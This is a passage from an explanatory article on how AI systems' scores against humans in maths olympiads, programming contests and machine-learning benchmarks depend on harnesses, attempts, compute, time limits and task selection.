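AutoFyn's tests also show how much the score depends on the harness, the software that prompts a model, stores its drafts and sends them back for revision. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its own provider's coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn, enough to move from bronze to gold with no change to the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.0 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved everything either way. AutoFyn's own developers reported these figures, and they have an interest in a large gain. Still, the claim that GLM 5.2 is at gold-medal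 level is incomplete without the name of the harness, as is any such claim about a model that doesn't already get the maximum score.

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, also tested four systems unofficially on the 2026 problems and reported a perfect 42 points for each. The systems came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot. AFP's account doesn't identify who marked the answers. So many systems now score at or near the maximum that the Olympiad can no longer rank the best ones or show how far they are ahead of the contestants.

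### Tao's altered Olympiads

Terence Tao, a mathematician and Fields medallist, responded to the 2025 results with a list of ways to make the Olympiad easier without changing a single problem. The grader who wrote *IMO 2025* recommends his post. Tao imagines a national team whose leader bends the rules:

- The students get several days for each problem.
- The leader rewrites the problems in a more convenient form before the exam.
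- The students may use calculators, textbooks, proof software or the internet.
- All six students work on the same problem together and share their progress.
- The leader steers them towards promising approaches.
- Each of the six writes a solution, and the leader submits only the best.
- If none of the solutions is good enough, the team quietly withdraws and nobody learns that it took part.

The students would still write every proof, but Tao thinks some who might miss bronze under normal conditions could reach gold under some of these altered ones. He therefore warns against comparing AI systems with contestants, or with each other, unless someone other than the competing companies has set the test conditions. He also declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods the companies hadn't disclosed before the contest.

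Most items on the list have a counterpart in the real entries. The 2024 systems had extra days and rewritten problems. In 2025, Google DeepMind gave Gemini a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints on Olympiad problems to its instructions. Human contestants also study old solutions and get advice from coaches, but in the exam room they have to work from memory.

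NVIDIA's 2026 system resembles the team that shares its work and submits the best solution. For each problem, three versions of the company's Nemotron model wrote 384 proof attempts in the first round. Two of the versions then judged each attempt a total of 16 times. If no proof got a perfect score in all 16 judgments, the system revised the most promising ones, for up to eight rounds. Up to three finalists per problem then received 48 more judgments each, and the system submitted the one with the highest average score.

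Whether this is an unfair advantage depends on what counts as the contestant. If it is a single run of the model, the system had hundreds of attempts. If it is the whole system, those attempts count as rough work, and the system was allowed one submission per problem, like everyone else. The second reading is fairer because the system had to judge its own proofs without human help, as a contestant does, and it failed on problems 3 and 6. But on that reading the result applies only to the whole system, and is no reason to expect gold-medal work from a single run of the same model.

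Quiet withdrawal is harder to detect. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* reports that some people involved in the marking raised this concern in 2025. They noted that the Olympiad publishes the marks even of contestants who score zero on a problem, but it was unclear what would be made public about AI entries. If only successful companies announce their results, the public record makes AI systems look better than they are. Publishing a full list of entrants and scores would solve this with very little effort.

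### Whether a machine should keep to the human clock

The time limit matters because a medal compares contestants who all had nine hours for the paper. With three days per problem, many would have scored higher, and the jury would have raised the medal boundaries to keep the proportions of medals the same. Nobody knows where 28 points would have ranked in that contest. So the 2024 result supports the claim that an AI system solved four Olympiad problems, but not that it performed at the level of a silver medallist.

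The argument against holding AI systems to the time limit is that the limit was set for a different purpose. An exam has to end at some point, and four and a half hours suits teenagers in a hall, but a mathematician who wants a proof will usually be happy to wait three days for it. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of 2024, which 604 of 609 contestants failed to solve, and that is strong evidence of its ability however long it took. Speed also depends partly on how much hardware a developer can afford, as AlphaGeometry's hardware needs showed.

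That last point also weakens the time limit as a safeguard. Tao compares it to a machine that accelerates time, letting students do months or years of work during a four-and-a-half-hour exam. In 2025 neither company disclosed how much computation its system had used, as participants in Jiang's discussion thread *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025) pointed out.

NVIDIA did disclose its compute use, which elapsed time alone doesn't show. The four proofs that earned full credit were ready within 76 minutes and all six submissions within 100, far inside the time limit. But finding those six proofs took 1,464 GPU-hours, equivalent to one GPU running for 61 days. Even problem 1, which needed the least compute, took 11.7 GPU-hours. The whole competition run used about 4,785 GPU-hours over nine hours of contest time, equivalent to roughly 530 GPUs running throughout.

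With a tenth of the hardware but the same model, time limit and graders, the system would have had about 250 GPU-hours for the first day's three problems. Its proof of problem 2 alone took 479 GPU-hours. Without that proof, its score would drop from 30 to 23, plus any partial credit, and 23 was the lowest score for silver.

A system's score can also depend on whether it works on the problems one at a time or in parallel. Suppose a hypothetical system can solve all six problems of the 2026 paper, but needs 500 minutes for one of them and 110 minutes for each of the others. A session lasts 270 minutes, so the slow solution would be too late in either case. If the system worked on one problem at a time, it could finish only two per session, for a total of 28 points, one short of gold before any partial credit. If copies of the system worked on the problems in parallel, they would finish five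 in time and score 35 points, six above the gold line.

To support a claim about medals, an entry must keep to the human time limit and should also report its hardware and total computation, as NVIDIA's did. An entry meant to show what AI can prove at all does not need the time limit, but its result should not be described as a medal. Reporting results at several time budgets, as is common in tests of machine-learning engineering, would serve both purposes.

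NVIDIA's researchers left their system running after the deadline. After 8 hours and 25 minutes, it found a better solution to problem 6. Independent mathematicians, working without the official mark scheme, gave this solution 4 points out of 7, which would raise the total from 30 to 33. The extra time did not improve the system's solution to problem 3.

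## Competitive programming: contest ratings and the number of submissions

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve a problem, and a server runs each program on hidden test cases with limits on time and memory. Because marking is automatic, there is no argument about graders like the one that followed the Mathematical Olympiad results. But automatic marking also makes it easy to try again, and the number of tries can determine whether an AI system gets a medal.

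Many published rankings of AI models against humans come from Codeforces, a website that hosts live contests and rates the participants. Its rules restrict the use of AI during contests, so researchers run models on past problems, work out where the models would have finished, and infer a rating from those places.

### From contest places to a rating

If participants A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the Elo formula gives the probability that A finishes ahead of B as

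P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

For ratings of 1800 and 1600, the exponent is −0.5. Since 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, the probability is 1/1.316, or 76%.

A model starts without a rating, so researchers use the formula in reverse. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CODEELO*, submitted models' programs to Codeforces itself and inserted each model into the official standings according to its score. If the human entrants have ratings r_1 to r_n and the model comes m-th, its rating r for that contest is the solution of

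m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400)).

Each term is the chance that one entrant finishes ahead of the model, so the sum is the expected number of people ahead. (Strictly, that is one less than the model's rank, but in a large contest the difference hardly matters.)

Suppose a contest has three opponents, rated 1200, 1600 and 2000. Their chances of finishing ahead of someone rated 1600 are 9%, 50% and 91%, so on average 1.5 of them will finish ahead of that person. A model that finished behind only one of them would be rated about 1810, because that is the rating at which the expected number of opponents ahead is 1.

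Quan and colleagues averaged these ratings over 54 contests. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI instead looked for the single rating that made a model's ranks across 12 contests most likely. This method gives no finite rating for a system that always finishes first, because a higher rating always makes that result more likely.

Ratings from single contests are noisy. Most models' ratings in CodeElo had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points between contests, which averaging across contests reduced to around 50. For the open-weight model QwQ-32B-Preview, rated 1261, 50 points either way spans the 59th to the 67th percentile.

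The choice of contests can matter much more. Codeforces has separate divisions for stronger and weaker participants, and a model's rating should ideally be similar in all of them. OpenAI's o1-mini was rated 1197 (58th percentile) in the combined Division 1 and 2 contests, which are open to everyone, and 1906 (96th percentile) in Division 3, which is for people rated up to 1600. Its overall rating of 1578 (89th percentile) therefore depends on the mix of contests.

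Quan and colleagues also dropped three Division 1 contests because most models struggled with even the simplest problems in them. Excluding contests based on the models' results probably raised the scores, since models tended to get higher ratings in easier divisions.

### Which people the percentile counts

CodeElo's percentile table covers all rated Codeforces users in November 2024. A rating of 1603 was at the 90th percentile and 2157 at the 99th. OpenAI compared its models with the site's leaderboard of active participants. The table below shows where ratings from OpenAI's paper fall in CodeElo's table.

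| System | Rating | Percentile given by OpenAI | Percentile among all rated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | 31st |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 63rd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 92nd |
| o1-ioi, without its selection strategy | 1807 | 93rd | 95th |
| o1-ioi, full system | 2214 | 98th | 99th |

The same rating puts GPT-4o ahead of either 11% or 31% of people. Part of the difference may come from accounts that people used once or twice and then abandoned. In Quan and colleagues' simplified description of the Codeforces system, a new account starts at 0 and moves halfway towards its latest performance after each contest. Someone who consistently performs at a level of 1200 would be rated 600 after one contest and 900 after two. A weak model can outrank many such accounts without being better than the people who used them.

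The entrants to a single contest are a third population. Division 1 requires a rating of at least 1900, so even its lowest-rated entrants are rated higher than about 96% of all rated accounts. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is also highly selective. The full o1-ioi system was at the 98th percentile on Codeforces but the 49th percentile at the 2024 Olympiad. The problems and rules also differed, but a large part of that drop surely comes from the stronger field.

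### Attempts that count and attempts that don't

Participants on Codeforces can resubmit after a failure, but they receive penalty points for doing so. Quan and colleagues allowed models eight submissions per problem and applied these penalties, but assumed that the models submitted every program within the first minute. OpenAI allowed ten submissions. For each problem the model solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts, so that the model gained little from its speed. OpenAI calculates that the rating would have been higher if it had used the model's real speed on a large computing cluster.

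OpenAI's models had one advantage over people because each of their submissions ran against the full set of tests. During a contest, people see only the results of preliminary tests and may find out later that their solution was wrong. OpenAI considers this a small difference because the preliminary tests in Division 1 are usually strong.

The number of attempts allowed per problem greatly affects a model's rating. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) rated OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, at 1793 with one attempt per problem and 2334 with up to ten. By the Elo formula, the model with up to ten attempts would finish ahead of the same model with one in 96% of contests.

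A limit on submissions also doesn't limit how many programs a system writes before choosing which to submit. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode systems generated up to a million candidates per problem and submitted ten, and the second version reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces. OpenAI's o3 later reached a rating of 2724, the 99.8th percentile, by generating 1,162 candidates per problem and using a learned scoring function to choose the submissions. On one problem, six of the 1,162 candidates were correct. Ten chosen at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but the scoring function chose a correct one for the first submission. The rating therefore measures the whole system rather than a single run of the model, as with NVIDIA's proof-writing system at the Mathematical Olympiad.

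### A gold medal with 10,000 submissions

The informatics Olympiad has six problems, each worth 100 points and divided into subtasks. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keeps the best score on each subtask. OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of o1 given further training on programming. The organisers provided a portal where the system could submit solutions under the contestants' conditions, with ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem.

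o1-ioi generated 10,000 candidates per problem. To choose among them, it wrote its own test inputs and grouped programs that produced identical outputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted programs from the best ones, starting with the hardest subtasks. OpenAI also calculated what other ways of submitting would have scored, and later ran o3 on the same problems.

| System | Submissions per problem | Points out of 600 | Standing |
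|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice | 50 | 156 | No rank given |
| o1-ioi, selection strategy | 50 | 213 | 49th percentile |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 | Above the gold line of about 360 |
| o3, tested later | 50 | 395.64 | Above the gold line |

Raising the submission limit from 50 to 10,000 per problem added 149 points, or 41% of the final score. The higher score earned gold, which goes to about the top twelfth of contestants, so the same model moved from the middle of the field to roughly the 92nd percentile. A contestant would have to submit a program every 0.6 seconds for ten hours to make 10,000 submissions on each of the six problems.

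With 10,000 submissions, o1-ioi does not need to identify which of its programs are correct, because the official tests do that. Its 362 points under this condition show that it could write enough correct code for a gold medal. With fewer submissions, it had to choose among its programs and scored 213 points. Its selection strategy gained 57 points over random choice, just over a quarter of what perfect selection would have gained. A contestant has to both write correct code and identify it, so only the 213 points support a claim about a rank at the Olympiad.

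o3 passed the gold line within the official limit and with a much simpler strategy. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. On difficult problems, o3 would sometimes write a slow but simple solution and use it to check the answers of its fast one. The test took place after the contest, but OpenAI reports that the problems were newer than the model's training data and that a search found no copies of them there.

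Even within the limit of 50 submissions per problem, later submissions can raise a system's score substantially. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, tested NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC on the 2025 Olympiad problems. In each round, the system wrote up to 200 programs, submitted ten different ones, and used their subtask scores to write the next batch. Its average score was 343.9 points after ten submissions per problem, passed the gold threshold of 438.3 after 30, and reached 502.0 after 50. Without feedback, the system needed 200 programs per problem to reach a similar score, 505. Human contestants get the same 50 submissions, so the rules allow this gain.

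### What models could solve in 2025

LiveCodeBench Pro also examined which problems models solved. Its 584 problems came from Codeforces, the informatics Olympiad and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), up to April 2025. The team collected them as the contests took place, before solutions appeared online. Olympiad medallists labelled each problem by the kind of thinking it required:

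- Knowledge-heavy problems need a standard technique and a careful implementation.
- Logic-heavy problems need a long, systematic derivation.
- Observation-heavy problems become short once the solver notices something.

Models did worse on observation-heavy problems than on the other two kinds. Most models' ratings were below 1500 on greedy algorithms, game theory and other observation-heavy topics. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the best model tested, exceeded grandmaster level, one of the top Codeforces ranks, only on combinatorics, dynamic programming and the segment tree data structure. Several of the categories where extra attempts helped most were observation-heavy, because a system can guess the pattern in these problems and let the judge check it.

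The medallists then compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini with 125 from people of similar rating. The model made 34 more algorithmic logic errors than the people did but 25 fewer implementation errors. It also failed the example printed in the problem statement 45 more times. People can run their program on the example before submitting, but the model could not run code, so some of these failures come from the test conditions.

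With a single attempt and no tools, the best model solved 53% of medium problems and none of the hard ones. Zheng and colleagues present the zero as evidence of a large gap between models and the best people. But fewer than 0.1% of participants can solve these hard problems, so failing them distinguishes a model only from that small group.

These results are now out of date. In September 2026, Ficek and colleagues reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.2 solved 83.8% of LiveCodeBench Pro problems with one attempt per problem. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Solvita*, used CodeElo's method to rate GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 2700–2850 when used alone, and above 3000 inside a system that plans, tests and repairs their programs.

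Those ratings need some caution because the models could have seen the problems and their official solutions during training. Li and colleagues describe their 12 contests, Codeforces rounds 952 to 963, as later than the models' training data. But OpenAI's paper dates Round 942 to April 2024 and Round 969 to August 2024, so the contests took place between those months, more than a year and a half before the ratings appeared.

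OpenAI's own Codeforces test left out one contest because an interactive problem, in which the program exchanges messages with the judge, was inconvenient to grade. Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high's rating dropped to around 1500 on interactive problems. One contest probably wouldn't have changed o3's rating much, but excluding it selected problems by format and removed a type on which a related model was weak.

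### When a rating rewards the best days

Some programming contests set problems that have no perfect answer. In the heuristic contests on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, participants might plan delivery routes and score better for a shorter total distance. The contests last either about four hours or one to two weeks. Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) worked with AtCoder to turn 40 of them into a benchmark, *ALE-Bench*.

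AtCoder gives each participant a performance score for every contest, based on rank, and combines these scores into a rating. The rating rewards high scores without penalising low ones, which encourages people to take risks and removes the incentive to submit only when they expect to do well. These incentives don't matter for a model, and a single exceptional result can inflate its rating. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend using the plain average of a model's performance scores.

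Rating and average performance can give very different ranks. With four hours to improve its programs, o4-mini-high had a rating of 2104, in the top 11.8% of people, but an average performance of 1520, in the top 22.3%. It scored 1600 or more on 32.5% of the problems, which is closer to the share for people rated 1600–1700 than to the 56.2% for people with ratings similar to its own.

A rating also depends on the number of contests, because AtCoder's system gives low ratings to people who have entered only a few. On a ten-problem subset, the same o4-mini-high results give a rating of 1386 (top 48.2%) and an average performance of 1411 (top 31.2%). The rating fell by 718 points and the average by 109, a gap that the subset's different problems can't explain.

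Averages still compare models and people under different conditions. o4-mini-high wrote more than 100 programs per problem, which Imajuku and colleagues consider unrealistic for people. But it had only four hours, even in contests that gave people a week or more. This time limit may partly explain why it averaged 1677 on short contests and 1307 on long ones.

### Live contests in 2025 and 2026

A live contest provides actual standings, uses problems that are new to everyone, and runs all submitted programs on the same server. However, the hardware used to write those programs differs. Contestants work at a single computer, while Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC has 550 billion parameters and generates many programs in parallel. This mismatch applies to every result below, as does the argument over human time limits at the Mathematical Olympiad.

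At the 2026 informatics Olympiad, a version of Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC that NVIDIA had adapted for the contest scored 535.4 out of 600, above the gold threshold of 361.12. The best of nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues ran the system before the problems became public, under the same time limit, submission limit and internet restrictions as the contestants.

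The problems, time limit and submission rules matched the Olympiad's, but the Olympiad did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings. The system cleared the gold threshold by so much that small irregularities would not change that result. First place is less secure, because the lead over Xu was 37 points, and the general version of the system gained 158 points on the 2025 problems between its tenth and fiftieth submissions.

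The ICPC World Finals, a contest for university teams, penalizes wrong submissions more heavily. In 2025, each team of three shared one computer and had five hours to solve 12 problems. The number of solved problems decided the ranking, and penalty time broke ties. Each wrong submission added 20 minutes of penalty time if the team eventually solved the problem. Ficek and colleagues note that both proprietary and open-weight models have reached gold-medal performance at the ICPC. Their system solved an average of 9.6 of the 2025 problems, while the fourth-placed team, the last to receive gold, solved nine.

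That comparison used the same problems but took place after the contest and counted only the number of problems solved. The system submitted programs in batches of ten, so any problem it solved in the second round would already have incurred 200 penalty minutes. It would still have earned gold with ten problems solved, but silver at best with nine and a heavier penalty than the fourth-placed team.

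AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic* lists one problem, a ten-hour limit and a wait of at least five minutes between submissions, with no penalty for resubmitting. An OpenAI agent came second in that final, according to Sakana AI, whose own ALE-Agent later finished ahead of all 804 human participants in a regular four-hour AtCoder contest. Both systems competed live on the same problems as the human contestants. Second place in the final may well be the harder result, because the finalists are among the best competitive programmers in the world, while anyone can enter the regular contests.

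The five-minute wait between submissions allows at most about 120 in ten hours, but it doesn't stop a system from testing thousands of programs on its own inputs while it waits. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* also closed submissions from 22:00 to 08:00 between the two days of the contest. People need that time to sleep, but a program could keep working through the night unless another rule prevented it.

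AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* announced a match between humans and an OpenAI agent as part of the contest, which had five problems with definite answers. The parallel *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* used the same problems and lasted seven hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reported that OpenAI's system solved all five problems and beat every human finalist. OpenAI also sponsored the event.

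The rules rank competitors by points and use time only to break ties, adding five minutes for each wrong attempt. The system scored the full 8,300 points, so it could have made dozens of wrong submissions and still beaten any finalist who had not also solved every problem.

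## Machine-learning engineering tasks: how the ranking changes with the time allowed

Machine-learning engineering tasks rarely have a clear end point, unlike programming contests, which end at a fixed time and leave nothing to improve once a program passes every test. Someone who trains a model to predict house prices can usually make it slightly more accurate with another day of work, so whether an AI system outranks people on such a task depends on how much time is allowed.

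METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The experts' attempts lasted eight hours. In the 2024 results, the agents outperformed the experts when the time budget was short but fell behind them when it was long.

Both results can be true of the same agent and the same people. Suppose an agent scores 40 points after one hour and 50 after eight. An expert spends most of the first hour reading the code and scores only 10 points in that time, but reaches 80 by the eighth hour. The agent leads by 30 points after one hour and trails by 30 after eight. Readers can see this reversal only if scores are reported for more than one time limit.

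### The best of several short runs

An agent can also split its time into several fresh attempts, which a person can't do because they remember the earlier ones. RE-Bench compared the best of several short AI runs with one long human run. If a one-hour run has a 20% chance of a strong result, the chance that at least one of eight independent runs gets one is 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%.

Whether it is fair to count only an agent's best run depends on who picks that run. If the task is to make a program faster, the agent can time each version itself, and picking the fastest is part of the job. If the score comes from hidden data, researchers who keep the highest-scoring run give the agent information that the human participants never had, much as the 10,000 submissions per problem did at the informatics Olympiad.

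*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. Agents had 24 hours per competition, and the main result is the share of attempts that would have earned a medal. OpenAI's o1-preview, in a harness built for Kaggle competitions, would have earned a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% with eight.

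The calculation behind the second figure is called pass@k. If an agent made n attempts at a competition and c of them earned a medal, the chance that k attempts drawn from those n include at least one medal is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. o1-preview made 16 attempts at each competition. If two of the 16 earned a medal, that competition adds 12.5% to the average with one attempt allowed and 77% with eight.

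Extra attempts helped GPT-4o more than extra time did. It earned medals in 8.7% of competitions with one 24-hour run and 11.8% with one 100-hour run. The best of six 24-hour runs, 144 hours in total, reached 17.0%, level with a single run of the much stronger o1-preview. Choosing the best run surely explains a good part of the gain over the 100-hour run, though the additional 44 hours may explain some of it. GPT-4o's medal count sometimes fell during the 100-hour runs because the harness replaced a better solution with a worse one.

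Extra resources improve a system's rank only if the system can use them effectively. GPT-4o did about as well without a graphics processor as with one or two, and in the logs that Chan and colleagues read, it never tried to use the second.

### Medals from competitions that have ended

Kaggle lists 5,673 completed competitions. Chan and colleagues dropped those run by the community, which left 586, and chose 75 by hand. They kept competitions relevant to current machine-learning engineering and excluded those whose grading or data they couldn't reproduce. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of the 75, not counting the time to train models, and would need more than ten hours for 15.

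Results depend heavily on which competitions are chosen. Weco AI, the company behind the harness, had announced that its agent beat more than half of human competitors on Kaggle. Chan and colleagues found that the models available at the time of that announcement would beat the median human score in only about 10% of MLE-bench competitions. They attribute the gap to MLE-bench's harder selection of competitions.

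Kaggle often keeps its test data secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues built a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. They then compared the agent's score on the new test with the final leaderboard of the original competition, so s and F, in the notation used earlier, come from different tests.

Scoring the agent on a new test set matters most where human scores are close together. In a hypothetical image-classification competition, the bronze cutoff is 91% accuracy and the new test set has 2,000 images. For a model whose true accuracy is 91%, the standard error of its score is about 0.6 percentage points. If 150 teams finished between 90.4% and 91.6%, luck alone could place the agent above most of them. An easy batch of test images would have helped every team in the original competition, but only the agent is scored on the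 new set.

Chan and colleagues checked that sample submissions and gold-medal submissions gave results on the new data consistent with the old leaderboard. Averaging over 75 competitions also cancels much of the luck. It doesn't remove differences that affect every competition in the same direction:

- Agents often have newer methods and software than the original teams had.
- Models may have read the winners' published solutions during training.
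- People often had weeks or months, while the agents had 24 hours.
- People could often make up to five submissions a day and see a score for each, while the agents could check only that a submission was valid.

To test for memorised solutions, Chan and colleagues rewrote the competition descriptions to hide where they came from. GPT-4o earned medals at almost the same rate with the rewritten descriptions (8.4%) as with the originals (8.5%), but the researchers give no assurance that this will hold for later models. The leaderboard is a usable approximate baseline when results are averaged over many competitions, but it is a poor baseline for an agent that barely earns a bronze medal in a single competition.

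A bronze medal can mean beating anywhere from about 60% to about 90% of teams, depending on how many entered. Bronze goes to the top 40% when there are fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 when there are 250 to 999, and the top 10% when there are 1,000 or more. The medal rate also doesn't show how the agent did in competitions where it won no medal. o1-preview beat the median team in 29.4% of competitions, so in the other 70% or so it did no better than the median or had no valid submission.

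Chan and colleagues also note that o1-preview averaged seven gold medals, while Kaggle's grandmaster title requires five. They caution that the data were altered and that some of the competitions never awarded medals. The agent had 75 competitions in which to win its golds, and a medal count does not show how many a human grandmaster entered.

Medal rates have risen a lot since then. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports medals in 43.56% of attempts on all 75 competitions, including gold in 22.67%. Its developers suggest that the agent can outdo most machine-learning researchers on specific complex tasks. The medals support only the narrower claim that the agent's score would have beaten most of the Kaggle teams that entered those competitions, and those teams are not a sample of researchers.

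*EurekAgent* (2026) reports a medal rate of 85.71%, or six of seven competitions with one run each. One more failure would have lowered the rate to 71%. The developers sorted the 22 simplest competitions by how often earlier agents had won medals, then sampled two easy ones, two medium and three hard. Comparing 44% on the full set with 86% on these seven doesn't show which agent is better or how much the field improved between the two papers.

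### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, uses people's working time differently. It is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. Some of the tasks come from RE-Bench, and most of the others are also in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

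METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in 2 and 8 hours, the task counts as a 4-hour task. Each model then attempts every task several times. Finally, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, researchers fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's success from the logarithm of the human time. In one common notation,

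P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 8 hours and b = 0.7, the model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability is therefore only two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard tasks are, not how long an agent spends on them. An agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent doesn't have even odds on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and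 had mixed results on the rest.

A time horizon isn't a human rank either, because it doesn't measure what share of people the model outperforms. People fail at long tasks too, so a model that completes half of the eight-hour tasks might still outperform the typical professional. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models with the human success rate at each task length instead of a fixed 50%. METR has given those human success rates little weight because its participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

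Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

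Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people whom METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so people have probably lost much of the advantage they had with long time budgets in 2024, at least on work of this kind.

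### Whose times, and which tasks

A geometric mean of successful attempts leaves out everyone who failed. Suppose five people try a task, two finish in 4 and 9 hours, and three give up after 10 hours. The recorded time is 6 hours, although most of the group needed more than 10. If a model solves this task, it counts as solving a 6-hour task, which makes the model's time horizon too short.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the reported pace of progress is more robust than any single horizon estimate. Whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks remains untested. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, which could also distort the trend.

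METR's participants also lacked the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. It thinks their times probably overstate how long an expert would need, which would make the horizons too long. A model with a two-hour horizon may match a contractor new to the project but be well behind the engineer who wrote it.

Most of the human completion times for the longest tasks are estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Too few tasks were hard enough to show the model's limit. Analysis choices also matter more in this range. A correction that METR (2026)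 described in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

The January update also shows that changing the tasks can change the estimates. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new task selection and to random variation between runs, and says it had no rigid criterion for choosing the tasks.

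The scoring creates a more serious selection effect. METR chose tasks that a program could mark, which favours clear instructions and definite goals. Developers also train models most successfully on work with checkable answers. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the overall quality of their work than when a program marked it.

The November 2026 report included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on these tasks too. METR rates the newer ones "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

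Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because the long horizons are extrapolations and the companies measured different work, but they are still far larger than the 28–47% correction for failed human attempts. A horizon of 27 hours is evidence about well-specified tasks with automatic marking, but a poor guide to how long a model could do a researcher's job unaided.

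### People who work with an AI assistant

Human times and scores also depend on the tools people may use. *WeirdML time horizons* points out that METR let the human participants in RE-Bench use language models. WeirdML's baseline is a median AI researcher working without AI, but its human times are estimated rather than measured. People finish sooner with AI help, so the same model gets a shorter time horizon when the baseline allows that help.

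The choice of assistant can matter as much as the decision to allow one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result. This was a pilot on a single task, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. But if METR had used this task to measure time horizons, changing only the assistant would have turned an eight-hour task into a 4.4-hour one.

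*AppSci-Bench* compares an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 with people who could use the same model through Claude Code, a coding assistant. Two people attempted each task. Each score below measures how well the finished AI system did its job, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System to build | Weaker person | Stronger person | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice review | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Call records | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
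| Compliance review | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline service | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Customer-data questions | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank service | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
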